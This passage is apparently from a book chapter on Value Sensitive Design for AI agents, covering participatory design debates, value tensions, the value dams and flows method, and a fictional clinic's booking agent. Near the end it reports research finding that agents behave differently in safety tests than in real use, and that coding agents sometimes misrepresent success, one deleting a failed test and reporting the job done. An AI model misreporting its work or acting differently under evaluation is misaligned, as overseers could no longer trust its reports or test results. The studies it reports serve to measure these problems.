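3. Each side drafts conversations with the agent. They act out both versions, and the transcript serves as a prototype.

The outsiders begin with situations, as in a VSD interview, rather than a list of their values. Working separately should also make it harder for an engineer to dismiss an idea before anyone has written it down, although Sadek and colleagues do not claim to have solved the problem of unequal power between participants.

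The 2023 version only proposed an evaluation. Sadek later described workshops in which industry practitioners used the framework on a fictional case. In the journal version, Sadek, Calvo and Mougenot (2025) report that the framework made agents' creators more sensitive to values and empowered users. Sadek now leads the HIVE CAI Research Lab at Cambridge. Its July 2026 research agenda, *Human Interactions, Values, and Experiences with Conversational AI*, reports that users rated prototypes made with the framework as 50% better aligned with their creators' intended values than a control prototype, and 60% better aligned with the users' own values.

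The second figure is more informative, because a workshop that spends hours naming values should produce a prototype that reflects them better than a workshop that never named any. The original plan was to have a designer write the control alone, and any gain might then have come simply from inviting outsiders. According to Sadek's later account, a group designed the control together without the framework, which is a fairer test. But the laboratory's document doesn't give the number of raters or the scale they used, so the size of the improvement is hard to judge.

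### Designing for people who are not in the room

In *They Make Us Old Before We're Old*, Estrada and colleagues (2024) worked with 13 older adults at a senior centre in San Francisco's Tenderloin, a neighbourhood with high rates of poverty and drug use. The subject was a voice assistant for health at home that would ask its user questions, report to the doctor and keep the user company. Over four 90-minute sessions, participants made more than 50 prototypes from craft materials.

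Most participants wanted control over the assistant before they would consider using it. One designed an earpiece that would hide its wearer from the system. Another said he might not want his family to have the information he gives his doctor. Participants feared that data about drug use could reach employers or insurers. They also saw benefits. A woman with dementia hoped the assistant would help her find words, since other people get frustrated when she repeats herself.

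Participants were less careful with other people's privacy. One prototype was a camera at the front door that would check how much money a caregiver had on arriving and leaving, and lock the door if the amount had increased. For people living on the street, participants proposed video surveillance of their tents and an implanted device that they could not lose. According to So and colleagues, these designs went beyond what participants were comfortable with for themselves. No caregivers were there to object, though some participants hinted that they had once been homeless.

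Talking about others also let participants protect themselves. Six of the 13 identified as LGBTQ+ on a questionnaire, and several designed features for LGBTQ+ older adults, but nobody talked about their own experience of being LGBTQ+. A researcher who hears about "a friend" may therefore be hearing about the speaker, and pressing for a second "why?" in front of the group could do harm. A private interview afterwards, which So and colleagues recommend, is safer.

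None of these studies gives much evidence about people whom an agent affects without serving them. Liao and Muller asked volunteers to imagine being the robot's buyers. The students in Cheon and colleagues' study imagined living with a shared robot, and the older adults were the assistant's intended users. Sadek and colleagues' framework allows for outside experts and the general public, but the published summary of its results mentions only creators and users. The plaza study is still the better model for indirect stakeholders, because its researchers sought out the people on camera.

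### Room to refuse

A story can also lead its readers to an answer. In "The Nanny Bot", the parents have already decided to buy the robot, and in the final paragraph they are excited about it. A participant who thinks that no robot should look after a baby has to contradict the ending. The orchard story offered only two options, but fortunately the participants ignored that limit.

So and colleagues deliberately led their participants with a provocative example, to make embarrassing subjects easier to discuss. Their warm-up exercise introduced "Toilet Buddy", a toilet that analyses its user's waste and offers to chat. One man said he would destroy it with a hammer. In the final questionnaire, nine participants named privacy as the most important ethical issue. They may have thought so anyway, but spending the first day discussing a toilet that monitors its user may have influenced their answer.

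In *Value-Sensitive AI for Prayer*, Kwon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) took more care to find out what people valued before showing them any AI. Eight Korean Christians in their twenties kept prayer diaries for two weeks, producing 113 entries. From the diaries and interviews, the researchers identified four values: self-reflection, serenity, community and authenticity (sincerity and a genuine connection with God). They then drew up four imaginary AI systems to assist prayer and discussed them with 21 Korean Christians.

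Participants cared most about authenticity, and many felt that the mere presence of AI reduced it, especially when the AI guided the prayer. One of the diarists had already tried a ChatGPT-based system that wrote the whole prayer for him and left him nothing to think through. He preferred a Bible app that asked him questions. Kwon and colleagues conclude that designers should accept not using AI as a legitimate choice. Participants could reach that answer because the researchers had presented the four systems as material for discussion, not as products to improve.

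The diaries also showed that what people say can differ from what they do. One woman said that technology in prayer felt like "damaging a part of nature". Most participants were reluctant to let technology into their prayers, yet they also described using Bible apps and praying together by video call. They may still have been sincere, since finding a verse on a phone is very different from letting an AI compose a prayer. Opinions also change with circumstances. One participant said that people regarded remote worship as heresy before the pandemic.

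Nobody has encountered an unbuilt agent, so people can only predict how they would behave towards it. The best substitute is to ask about the most similar thing they have already done, and to check their answers against a record if one exists. Even then, they may behave differently with the finished agent.

### The clinic's unfinished story

The owner and the receptionist write their story from the position of the father whose daughter emailed about his knee. He receives a message about a change that he never asked for:

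> My knee has been bad since Tuesday, but I have an appointment on Monday and I can wait. This morning, Thursday, my phone buzzed at eight. "Good morning, Mr Hale. We look forward to seeing you today at 11.20." It came from the clinic's usual address. I looked at the calendar in the kitchen, where I had written Monday. On Thursdays at eleven I drive my neighbour to her dialysis, and she has nobody else to take her. I rang my daughter, who was teaching and didn't pick up. Then I read the message again. It said I could reply at any hour.
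>
> [Continue the story here.]

The story stops when Mr Hale has to decide whether to reply, phone, turn up or do nothing, a choice every patient has faced in some form. The owner had added a last line in which Mr Hale was pleased to be seen so soon, but the receptionist crossed it out.

They disagree about whether the story should mention the AI, because mentioning it may lead people to write about robots, but nobody can object to an AI they haven't been told about. They decide to leave it out at first. Once a patient has finished the story, the interviewer explains that an AI agent moved the appointment after an email from the daughter. The interviewer asks whether that was all right or not all right, and then asks why at least twice. The patient can also change the ending.

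Patients who cannot write will hear the story read aloud and tell the rest of it in their own words. The receptionist offers to do this, but many of these patients depend on her for appointments and might say what they think she wants to hear. Instead, a student on placement whom they have never met will see each patient alone. The student will also ask what they did the last time the clinic changed an appointment, and the receptionist will compare the answers with the booking history of patients who agree to the comparison.

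They try the story on the receptionist's uncle. He writes that Mr Hale cancels on his neighbour, goes to the clinic and says nothing to anyone. When the student asks why, he says Mr Hale must have agreed to the change and forgotten. She asks why Mr Hale wouldn't check. "At my age," he says, "you don't go round asking people whether you've forgotten something." The receptionist writes "Not being made to doubt your own memory" in an empty row of the table.

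## How much say participants get: the dispute with Participatory Design

The receptionist's uncle has added a value to the clinic's table, but he has no say in what the owner does about it. A design team uses interviews and unfinished stories to learn what people care about, then makes the decisions itself. In Participatory Design (PD), the people who will use a system help make the decisions.

Participatory Design (PD) developed in Scandinavia in the 1970s and 1980s, as employers brought computers into offices and factories. Researchers worked with trade unions so that workers would have a say in technology that was going to change their jobs. The law helped them. Sweden's 1976 co-determination act, for instance, obliges employers to negotiate with the union before making major changes at work. In *Designing for Human Values in an Urban Simulation System*, a 2004 PD conference paper, Borning,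 Friedman and Kahn add that PD benefited from a fairly homogeneous culture with shared values and an egalitarian outlook.

PD's methods let people without technical training contribute. In the Utopia project of the early 1980s, Nordic graphic workers and researchers used cardboard mock-ups to design tools for laying out newspaper pages. In a future workshop, a group criticises the current situation, imagines alternatives without worrying about what is practical, and then plans what it can change. Other techniques reduce differences in power, since a clerk may not want to contradict a manager who is present.

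Elsewhere, rough prototypes became a standard tool, but Borning and colleagues observe that designers often dropped Participatory Design's commitment to workplace democracy and equal power. A company can have its staff build cardboard prototypes without giving them a say in what it buys.

### Too few values, too few people

VSD and PD both treat ethics as part of design, but the writings of VSD's founders contain three criticisms of PD: it covers too few values, it includes too few people, and it has no moral standard beyond what the participants agree on. The founders state the first two openly, while the third follows from other things they wrote.

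Friedman and colleagues write in their 2006 chapter that VSD goes beyond participation and democracy, which they treat as PD's values, to include all values, especially moral ones. They also write that VSD looks beyond the workplace to homes, schools and public life, but here they are contrasting it with computer-supported cooperative work, a separate field that studies how people use technology to work together, rather than with PD.

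PD researchers reply that their field has always been about values, even when it did not use the word. Iversen, Halskov and Leong made this case in 2010 and described ways for designers and participants to discover values together and develop them during a project. A year earlier, Halloran and colleagues had found that values came up in PD workshops whether or not anyone was looking for them.

The disagreement is partly about how openly designers discuss values. Some Scandinavians told VSD's founders that the method had an American flavour. Borning and colleagues suggest this may be because VSD examines values explicitly, while Scandinavian designers might take participation and democracy for granted. This doesn't fully answer the criticism, because a VSD team can finish its analysis without giving anyone outside the team a vote. A PD workshop guarantees participants a say, but privacy comes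 up only if one of them cares about it, whereas a VSD team will probably have it on its list from the start.

The 2004 paper says that PD traditionally considers the workers and managers of the organisation that will use a system. For UrbanSim, the city simulation, these would be the staff and elected officials of regional planning organisations. VSD would add advocacy groups, neighbourhood associations, residents and voters. Borning and colleagues acknowledge that PD projects often include more groups than they used to. They claim only that VSD includes indirect stakeholders explicitly, as a matter of principle and from the start.

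UrbanSim also shows how little this can change in practice. When the paper appeared, the planning organisations were taking part in design discussions and workshops, and users had an active email list. The team's knowledge of residents came mostly from published research, including a Seattle project in which hundreds of residents had helped to choose measures of sustainability. The team planned to interview a range of stakeholder groups later that year. VSD had led the team to consider residents' concerns, but users still had the most influence on the software, much as in traditional PD. The project was far from finished, though, and by 2008 the team was working on a process that would let stakeholders guide the system's development.

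Including more people also leaves less time for each of them. Even with a shortened list of stakeholders, a full study can take too long for a company with a product to release. Borning and colleagues were therefore developing "Discount VSD", a set of quicker techniques that would inform a design without producing statistically significant results.

In practice, PD tends to give a few people a large say, while VSD tends to give many people a small one. Which is better depends on whom the agent affects. PD suits an agent that draws up a bakery's shifts, because it mostly affects the bakers. But if an agent phones strangers to sell them insurance, the people with the most reason to object do not work for the company, so a workshop with its sales staff would miss them.

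### Who can make a company listen?

VSD's founders concede that PD has dealt with power more fully than they have. The 2006 chapter credits PD with a substantial body of analysis and with techniques for making unequal groups more equal. According to the 2004 paper, VSD needs this help because PD in its original form could rely on the law, whereas VSD "ultimately rests on an appeal to the standing of the values at stake".

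That appeal worked for UrbanSim because hardly anyone would argue for a biased simulation, and because its first users were public agencies. In other projects, Borning and colleagues write, it "may well run hard against the realities of economic and political power". They hope that VSD will then at least produce better alternatives, which political parties, government agencies and citizens' groups can use in their arguments. Such alternatives help because a company can no longer say that its design was the only possible one, but they are much weaker than a law that forces the company to negotiate.

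In one VSD project, researchers helped to design a system for sharing code and knowledge inside a large software company, and surveyed employees about the benefits and harms they expected. Yetim (2011), in *Bringing Discourse Ethics to Value Sensitive Design*, reports that employees had only a limited part in the design because management did not value PD for this project. Researchers could therefore use VSD in a company where PD was unwelcome. Employees got a survey they might not otherwise have had, but management may have accepted VSD partly because it left management in charge.

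### Are some values universal?

The criticism about moral standards is that a group can agree on something wrong, and nobody has grounds to object if agreement among the participants is the only test. Yetim quotes a 2003 handbook chapter in which Friedman and Kahn write that values such as privacy and human welfare have a "moral epistemic standing" that does not depend on whether a particular person or group upholds them. The passage doesn't mention Participatory Design, but if it is right, a group that votes to violate someone's privacy can be mistaken even if the vote was fair.

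VSD makes a related claim, that people everywhere hold certain values. Friedman and colleagues give the example of Inuit families in igloos, who have no separate rooms but do have conventions that ensure some privacy. Cultures seem to differ a lot when a value is described concretely, as a list of permitted and forbidden acts, but much less when it is described abstractly. For example, one family may expect an agent to tell a woman's brothers where she is, while another would be furious if it did. Both families probably want some control over what outsiders learn about them.

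The 2006 chapter describes this claim as empirical, based on psychological and anthropological data about what people value rather than a philosophical argument about what they ought to value. It adds that some values clearly belong to particular cultures. A draft from June 2003 already limited the claim to "certain values" but included neither of these explanations. The draft also described its list of twelve values as having "a distinctive claim on resources in the design process". The published chapter presents the list, which now includes courtesy, as a heuristic, so the founders had begun to soften their position before their critics asked them to.

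An empirical claim cannot provide the moral standard by itself, and the chapter warns that facts do not logically entail values. Slavery was legal in many societies for most of recorded history, but this doesn't make it right. Likewise, if every culture turned out to value privacy, someone would still have to argue that a design team ought to protect it. The 2004 paper carefully says that psychological research "bolstered" the appeal to moral values, and does not suggest that such research could replace that appeal.

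Also, people share values mainly in the abstract, but designers have to make concrete decisions. A team can be certain that everyone values privacy and still not know whether its agent may tell the brothers.

The data are also open to dispute. Saab argued in 2008 that privacy and autonomy are values of individualist cultures and that other cultures put group cohesion first, though Saab also wanted more evidence for this. Friedman and colleagues could reply that group-minded cultures value privacy in some more abstract sense. But the more abstract their definition, the harder it is to imagine a finding that would count against their claim.

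### A request to claim less

Borning and Muller wanted VSD to temper its position on universal values by taking no position on whether values are universal and letting each project defend its own view. They worried that a group that believes in universal values may come to see itself as their keeper and impose them on others, sometimes with tragic results.

They also argued that publications should make the voices of participants and researchers clearer. Publications should quote participants directly, because a researcher who paraphrases them may report her own opinions as theirs, and researchers should not write as an anonymous "we".

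VSD's founders have adopted some of this advice. In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues ask designers to describe their own backgrounds and perspectives. They quote a statement in which the team that worked on interviews from the Rwanda tribunal lists its members' professions and earlier work in the region, and says that the project is independent of the Rwandan government, the tribunal and the United Nations. This helps readers judge whose interests might have shaped the work, but it doesn't give participants any more power. Researchers can quote people at length and describe themselves honestly, and still build what they had planned. Borning and Muller also recommended that VSD projects consider explicitly committing to design together with participants and share power with them, which would change more.

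VSD could drop the universal claim and still keep its moral standard. Someone can believe that reading a stranger's letters is wrong without believing that every culture objects to it, but they then need some other way to show that it is wrong.

### Justifying a rule by argument

Yetim proposes discourse ethics, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's theory that a moral rule is valid only if everyone it affects approves, or could approve, of it as a participant in an open argument. Habermas rejects the idea that values exist independently of people. In a society with many different ways of life, he writes, such "moral realism scarcely seems defensible". He thinks people partly construct moral rules when they argue about them.

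Habermas separates three kinds of question that a group can face when it asks what to do. The examples here, about a hotel with an AI agent, are new:

- **Pragmatic:** what is the best way to reach a goal that everyone has accepted? Which software will understand the guests' accents?
- **Ethical:** what is good for us, given who we are? Does a family that has run the hotel for sixty years want an AI to greet its guests?
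- **Moral:** when interests conflict, which rule is equally good for everyone? May the agent tell one guest which room another guest is in?

Yetim objects that VSD uses "ethical" and "moral" as synonyms, even though moral reasons take precedence over ethical ones, and ethical reasons over pragmatic ones. The distinction matters when a group has to decide how much weight its own agreement carries. The family can decide among themselves whether an AI suits their hotel, but their agreement isn't enough to settle what happens to a guest who is hiding from her husband.

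Habermas adds two principles for moral questions. The principle of universalisation requires that everyone concerned can accept, without coercion, the foreseeable consequences and side effects of everybody following a rule. The principle of appropriateness requires people to ask also whether a valid rule fits the particular case. The hotel's guests could probably all accept a rule that the agent never reveals a room number, and also an exception for the fire brigade.

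Yetim used these ideas to examine VSD's publications. Neither the 2006 chapter nor the case studies explained how a team should find the relevant stakeholders. Design teams also analysed the moral values on their own, so other people had little chance to reflect on those values before the team built them in. UrbanSim, for example, helped residents argue about the future of their city, but gave them no comparable way to argue about the values built into the software. Yetim relied on published accounts, so he may have missed discussions that nobody wrote up.

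To fill the gap, he recommends a set of questions about where a project gets its motivation, power, knowledge and legitimacy. A team might ask who benefits from the agent, who can change it, whose expertise counts and who speaks for the people it affects. The team answers each question twice, once for how things are and once for how they should be. If the answers differ, the participants have something specific to argue about.

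Ideally, such an argument would be free of coercion, with unlimited time and all the relevant information. No real meeting meets these conditions, and Yetim accepts that teams can only achieve partial justifications. AI agents make this harder because many of the people they affect will never attend a meeting. The team then has to judge what those people could accept, which again puts designers in charge of deciding what is good for others. Discourse ethics at least gives them a question to ask. "Could the woman who gets this email accept the rule that produced it?" is easier to discuss than whether privacy has moral standing, and someone can ask her.

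### Interrupting the designers

Some methods combine participation with VSD's attention to values. The 2017 survey describes one, the value sensitive action-reflection model. Participants begin to design something together. At several points the organisers give them a prompt, such as a value scenario, and ask them to revise the design if they think it needs changing. Some prompts come from professional designers and others from stakeholders.

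Yoo and colleagues tried this in 2013 with service providers, police officers and homeless young people. The participants used paper and clay to prototype ways that mobile phones could keep the young people safer. The researchers' prompts included a scenario written by a stakeholder and one of the Envisioning Cards.

Suppose warehouse workers use this model to design an agent that reassigns shifts when someone is ill. They will probably think of fairness and of how much notice they get. They could then learn from a prompt about a childminder who gets a call at five in the morning whenever the agent moves a parent's shift, even if none of them had thought of her and she did not attend.

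This partly answers the criticism that PD includes too few people. It does not provide a moral standard beyond agreement, because the workers can hear about the childminder and still leave the design unchanged. The survey presents the 2013 project as an example of the method and does not report how the prompts changed the prototypes. Prompts also do not address unequal power within the group. A homeless teenager may not say much in front of a police officer, so a team that mixes such groups still needs PD's techniques for equalising power.

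### A unanimous vote at the clinic

The supplier offers the clinic a version of the agent that also answers the phone and records every call, including those it passes on to the receptionist. This version can record with or without an announcement. The owner asks the whole staff to decide.

The receptionist likes the idea, because she gets blamed when a patient remembers a different appointment time from the one in the calendar. One of the therapists says his mother hangs up as soon as she hears that someone may record the call. All six vote to record callers without telling them. Suppose the law where they live allows this.

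The vote looks good by the standards of early PD, since workers and management decided together. But five of the six voters work for the owner, who is the other voter, so a PD practitioner would want to know whether they felt free to disagree. The staff meet again without the owner and vote on paper. The result is the same, except that the receptionist now adds a condition she had not wanted to mention before, that the owner must not use the recordings to judge her work. The receptionist had helped write the clinic's table, but nothing in it had suggested this problem.

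A VSD analysis draws attention to the callers, who are direct stakeholders but had no vote. The clinic has already decided that informed consent means patients know an AI is answering before they write. The same reasoning applies to a recording, because a caller cannot refuse one she doesn't know about. VSD therefore counts against the plan no matter how many of the staff support it. The claim that everyone values privacy adds little, because all six would say that they value it and that keeping the recordings inside the clinic protects it.

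Under discourse ethics, the staff must defend a general rule, such as "any business may secretly record the people who phone it". The receptionist phones her bank, her doctor and her son's school, and realises she would not accept this from any of them. The therapist admits that his mother would be angrier about a secret recording than about an announced one. However, the six people at the clinic are still guessing what callers would say.

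The staff's main mistake was to agree on behalf of people who were not there. A PD process that included callers might well have stopped the plan without any theory about the standing of privacy, so the vote is weaker evidence than it first seems that design needs a moral standard beyond agreement. Including a few callers would not solve everything, because even a panel of patients who all approved could not consent for someone phoning the clinic for the first time. If every caller knew about the recording and freely agreed to it, it would no longer be secret, and most of the objection would disappear.

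The case therefore gives more support to VSD's criticism that Participatory Design leaves people out than to its criticism that the approach lacks a moral standard beyond what participants agree on. Such a standard is more useful when someone cannot take part in any argument, such as a toddler whose father describes her injuries on the phone.

The owner puts the new version on hold. She invites two of the patients who have to phone to the next staff meeting, offers to pay them for their time, and gives each a vote. One is the woman whose hands shake too much to type. She listens to the receptionist's reasons for wanting a record of what callers agreed to, and asks why the agent can't just read the time back to her before she hangs up.

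## Settling conflicts between the values of different groups

The patient found a way to give the receptionist and the callers most of what they want. If the agent reads the time back and sends it in a text message, the receptionist has her evidence without the clinic recording anyone.

VSD calls a conflict like this a value tension, meaning that supporting one value, or one group's value, makes another harder to support. Friedman and Hendry explain that VSD researchers first spoke of trade-offs, then of value conflicts and finally of tensions, because the word affects what designers look for. For example, a local network with no internet connection can protect both privacy and security, but a team that expects a trade-off will assume it must give up some of one to get more of the other. Such a network also makes information harder to reach, which is a problem for a third value, access.

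In their 2017 survey, Friedman and colleagues recommend treating tensions between values as "constraints on the design space" rather than as either/or choices. Each value rules out some designs, and the team looks for a good one among the rest. They acknowledge that a design sometimes supports one value only by hindering another. The people affected may then need a long discussion to find a solution they can all accept.

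Values can be in tension within one person. Someone may want her friends to be able to reach her at any hour and also want an afternoon without interruptions. She may want an AI agent to make bookings without bothering her, but still want to know what it has agreed to in her name. Tensions also arise between two people, such as a parent who wants to know where a teenager is and a teenager who wants independence.

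Friedman and Hendry illustrate a tension between groups with a newspaper whose new computer system let editors open reporters' files without asking or telling them. Editors wanted to know how stories were progressing, while reporters wanted to keep unfinished drafts private, so some reporters hid drafts in files with obscure names. That trick would probably fail against an agent that searched every file each evening and sent the editor a summary, so people who lose out in such a conflict may find an agent harder to work around than older software.

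When values clash, one approach Friedman and Hendry suggest is to look for an action that people can accept for different reasons. Suppose an agent runs a household's dishwasher and water heater at off-peak times. One person wants lower bills and another wants to protect the environment, but they can approve the same schedule without settling which matters more. Their agreement may end if the cheapest hours stop being the ones with the cleanest electricity.

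The other approach is to pause, in case someone has a better idea or circumstances change, as the clinic's owner did with the phone version. Pausing also has a drawback, since anyone badly off under the current arrangement stays that way. If neither approach works, Friedman and Hendry hold the designer responsible for the decision.

### From a value to something a programmer can build

A programmer cannot build "accountability" without knowing what the software should do. A values hierarchy, which the philosopher Ibo van de Poel described in 2013, links a value to specific design requirements in steps. The value is at the top. The norms below it are properties the technology should have to support the value. Each norm has design requirements below it that are specific enough to carry out.

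*Designing for Human Rights in AI* (Aizenberg and van den Hoven, 2020) applies this to AI. In the paper's example, the value is privacy, and one of its norms is that people give informed consent to the use of their data. The corresponding requirement is that the system uses the data only after the person has opted in. A requirement can also concern what people do, such as who has to check a decision.

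The receptionist's side of the argument about phone calls looks like this:

- **Value:** accountability.
- **Norm:** the clinic and the caller can both find out later which time they agreed on.
- **Requirement:** the agent records every call.

The requirement conflicts with the callers' informed consent but the norm does not, so the staff can keep the norm and replace the requirement with a text message that confirms the time. Before a team concludes that two values are incompatible, it should check whether the conflict comes only from a requirement that can be replaced.

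Aizenberg and van den Hoven describe each item in the hierarchy as existing "for the sake of" the one above it. The lower item may be a means to the higher one, a smaller goal that contributes to it, something that makes it possible, or the removal of an obstacle to it. Nobody can deduce the lower levels from the higher ones. For example, another clinic might decide that accountability means a named person apologises for every wrong booking. The hierarchy cannot show which clinic is right, but it helps people see which step they disagree about.

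Sometimes a team can ease a tension between values by dividing a job between an agent and a person. Aizenberg and van den Hoven imagine a university that wants software to advise students on which courses to take. The goal is a plan that fits each student's grades and specialisation. But a human counsellor can also bring out interests that the student had not considered, and offer support in anxious moments. The software could draft the plan, and the counsellor could still meet with the student.

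### Value dams and flows

A team may still have several workable designs, each disliked by different people. It can choose among them using a method called value dams and flows. The team first removes the dams, which are options that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to. Among the rest, it favours the flows, which are options that many people find appealing.

Jessica Miller, Friedman and two others introduced the method in 2007 for the software company's code-sharing system that Yetim discussed. According to the University of Washington's *Value Sensitive Design Theory & Methods* (2009), the company was Microsoft, and the system, CodeCOOP, also let employees answer each other's questions. The designers had to balance privacy, reputation and people's awareness of what their colleagues were doing.

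Friedman and Hendry prefer specific questions, as they do in interviews. An employee might rate from 1 to 5 how strongly she agrees that she would be less inclined to trust an anonymous reply, rather than set a slider between reputation and trust.

The rule of thumb so far has been to remove an option when about 7 to 10% of people strongly object. The threshold is low because a few objectors can make a system fail if it depends on cooperation. For example, if a few experts refuse to answer questions on a site like CodeCOOP, the site becomes less useful to everyone. Friedman and Hendry call the right threshold an open research question.

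That reason does not apply well to agents. A stranger who gets an agent's emails never signed up for it, so she cannot make it fail by staying away. A team that wants a low threshold to protect her needs a moral argument as well as a practical one.

The definition of a flow has also changed. The university's page defined flows as features or policies that support people who might otherwise gain little from the system. In the later books and surveys, a flow is an option that a good percentage of people like, so it can favour a majority that already benefits.

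### Eleven heart patients

Denning, Borning and colleagues (2010), in *Patients, Pacemakers, and Implantable Defibrillators*, applied the method to their mock-ups of security systems for heart implants. In 2008, researchers had shown that cheap home-made equipment could change one implantable defibrillator's settings by radio and make it deliver a large shock. Stronger security could prevent this, but it could also lock out hospital staff in an emergency.

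Eleven patients at a Boston clinic gave usable ratings of the eight designs.

| Design | How emergency staff gain access | Liked | Disliked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical alert bracelet | Read the password on the back | 0 | 3 |
| Visible tattoo | Scan a password on the skin | 1 | 6 |
| Ultraviolet tattoo | Scan it under a special light | 2 | 3 |
| Plain wristband | Take it off | 0 | 4 |
| Wristband with a function the patient chooses | Take it off | 0 | 4 |
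| Wristband that calls for help | Take it off | 5 | 3 |
| Implant that detects an emergency | Wait for it to open access by itself | 3 | 2 |
| Device carried by medical staff | Hold it against the patient's body | 3 | 0 |

The wristbands show how a design can ease one tension and create others. They keep strangers out while the patient wears them, and anyone can remove them in an emergency. But patients complained that they needed recharging, looked bad and revealed a heart condition to everyone who saw them.

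Denning and colleagues did not set a percentage for removing a design. At the usual 7 to 10%, only the device carried by staff would have remained, because at least two of the 11 patients (18%) disliked each of the others. The comparison is rough, since disliking a design is milder than strongly objecting to it. The exact threshold also matters a great deal in such a small group, because one patient is 9% of it, so a single objection would remove a design at 7% but not at 10%.

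The researchers instead looked for a set of designs that together would suit most patients. They began with the device that nobody disliked and added the wristband that calls for help, which appealed mostly to other patients. These two designs gave seven of the 11 patients an option they liked. Adding the ultraviolet tattoo raised this to nine, although three patients disliked it. The remaining two patients liked none of the eight designs.

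This solution works best when each person can choose a design without imposing it on anyone else. A patient who hates tattoos doesn't have to get one, but a person who receives an agent's emails is affected by settings that someone else chose. Denning and colleagues warn that even for heart patients, offering several systems creates complications for regulation, cost and ease of use, and a system that is slow to use can be dangerous in an emergency.

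### A hundred answers about the clinic's agent

The clinic's owner is choosing between three versions of the agent that answers mail:

- **A** sends all its messages without review.
- **B** has a member of staff approve each message.
- **C** only books appointments, and says that it is an AI.

She asks 100 people. Ten are staff: the six who voted on the recordings, two therapists who cover holidays, a bookkeeper and the student on placement. Sixty are patients. The other 30 are outsiders who receive the clinic's messages, such as relatives, doctors' secretaries and insurers' clerks. She decides to remove any option that more than 10% strongly object to. The table shows the number of strong objections, with percentages.

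| Option | Staff (10) | Patients (60) | Outsiders (30) | Staff and patients (70) | Everyone (100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 (8.3%) | 9 (30%) | 5 (7.1%) | 14 (14%) |
| B | 4 (40%) | 0 | 0 | 4 (5.7%) | 4 (4%) |
| C | 0 | 2 (3.3%) | 1 (3.3%) | 2 (2.9%) | 3 (3%) |

Suppose she had asked only staff and patients. No option would have reached the 10% threshold for removal, so she would have chosen the one that the most people liked. People could name more than one option, and of the 70 asked, 49 liked A, 42 liked C and 21 liked B, so A would have won. But if she had set the threshold at 7%, which is also within the usual range, A would have been removed and C would have won.

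If she pools all 100 answers, she removes A because 14% strongly object to it. She keeps B because only 4% strongly object, although those four people are among the ten who might have to do the approving. C then beats B unless the outsiders overwhelmingly prefer B.

If she counts each group separately, she removes A because of the outsiders and B because of the staff, so only C remains. Any threshold from 4% to 29% would give the same result.

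Another weakness of pooling is that the result depends on how many people she happens to ask from each group. If she had asked 300 patients and the same share had objected to A, there would be 34 objections from 340 people, which is exactly 10%. A would then survive, even though the outsiders would be just as unhappy as before.

Separate counting gives small groups a lot of power. Two of the ten staff can remove an option that the other 98 people accept. If the owner had asked only the six regular staff, one person could have removed it. Every time she splits a row of her stakeholder table, she creates another group that could veto an option. Even with separate counting, she still has to decide whose claims count most.

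Considering each group's views separately is still better for an agent than pooling them, because the people an option harms may all belong to one group, and pooling can hide their objections. But when one or two people can rule out an option, the owner should find out why they object before dropping it.

She should read the reasons anyway, because a count gives every objection the same weight. For example, in Denning and colleagues' study, one Jewish patient associated a tattoo on the arm with concentration camps, while another patient associated tattoos with drunks.

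At the clinic, the one outsider who objects to C is a family doctor. She writes that a patient with a swollen calf after an operation may have a blood clot and needs to see a doctor the same day. If he asks the agent for an earlier appointment, it may offer him Thursday and he may wait. Her objection is about a possible death, but it is 1% of all the answers, so C passes every count at the owner's threshold. Several of the outsiders who object to A do so only because they are tired of automatic mail.

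A team can rank values instead of counting objections. In their 2006 chapter, Friedman and colleagues mention a notification service for office workers that Fuchs designed so that one person's wish for privacy overrides the group's wish to know what that person is doing. They also ask whether moral values should trump others, such as aesthetic preferences. VSD has no ethical theory to answer this, so the owner has to defend her own ranking. She decides that a risk to someone's life is a reason to change an option, even if only one person mentions it.

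### Changing the rules along with the software

The Microsoft project also shows that part of the solution may lie outside the software. Systems for sharing knowledge at work often fail because a few people do most of the writing while many others benefit. Software can make the writing easier, but engineers also need time to do it and managers who value it.

The researchers therefore designed the company's rules together with the features. They considered anonymous posts and public statistics on how often people used a contribution, and whether contributing should count in annual performance reviews. They surveyed employees about the proposed features and rules, and applied dams and flows to both. The final decisions favoured contributors because they did much of the work for little benefit.

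The researchers designed the system for one unit, which adopted it. Management then decided to release it throughout an organisation of more than 30,000 software engineers. According to *Integrating Technical with Other Investigations*, a handout for Friedman and Borning's University of Washington course, the project also included an evaluation of the system in use, with values in mind.

Adoption is good evidence of success here, since the main danger was that nobody would use the system. It is weaker evidence that the system respected everyone's values, because employees may use something their managers favour even if they dislike parts of it. It also doesn't show how much of the success came from the rules and how much from the features.

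The clinic's owner asks the four staff why they object to B. They expect to have to approve messages during their lunch break and to be blamed for the agent's mistakes. Both problems concern working conditions rather than the software, so she offers 20 paid minutes every morning and every afternoon for approving messages, and promises in writing to take responsibility for the agent's mistakes. Three of the four withdraw their objection. The fourth still objects because he doesn't want email to be part of his job.

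She then drafts version D, which works like C except that when someone asks for an earlier appointment, the agent books nothing until a therapist has read the message. The agent replies at once that a person will read the request when the clinic opens, and explains where to get help if the problem cannot wait. She applies this to every such request so that the agent does not have to judge which ones are medical.

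Nobody has rated D yet, so she has to ask all three groups again. Some patients will miss getting an earlier slot at midnight. The doctor approves, because a therapist may recognise a possible blood clot. The patient whose hands shake too much to type likes D because a slot that comes free at night may still be there when she phones at eight.

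## Checking the agent in use

Almost everything the clinic's owner knows about version D comes from people imagining it, and on VSD's interactional view, real use will bring some surprises. This is one reason some researchers want to extend the method to cover an AI system's whole life.

The agent's own behaviour is also uncertain, and testing it beforehand is a limited guide to how it will behave in use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. In the tests, an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect explanations shifted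 the results in opposite directions.

The gap is in the reassuring direction here, but an owner who tests her agent on twenty invented emails still can't assume it will treat real ones the same way, so she also has to look at what it does with real mail. Zhang (2026) did this for programming in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, using records of 8,600 real sessions. In about 2% of them, the agent seriously misrepresented its success. One agent that had to convert a set of software tests deleted one it had failed to convert and reported the job as done, so anyone who read only its final summary would have thought it had succeeded.

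### A million posts about OpenClaw

A log shows what an agent did, but not whether anyone minded. The largest VSD study of an agent, which Ma and colleagues released in September 2026, used what people wrote about OpenClaw on the discussion site Reddit. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on its user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp. The researchers selected the posts in four steps:

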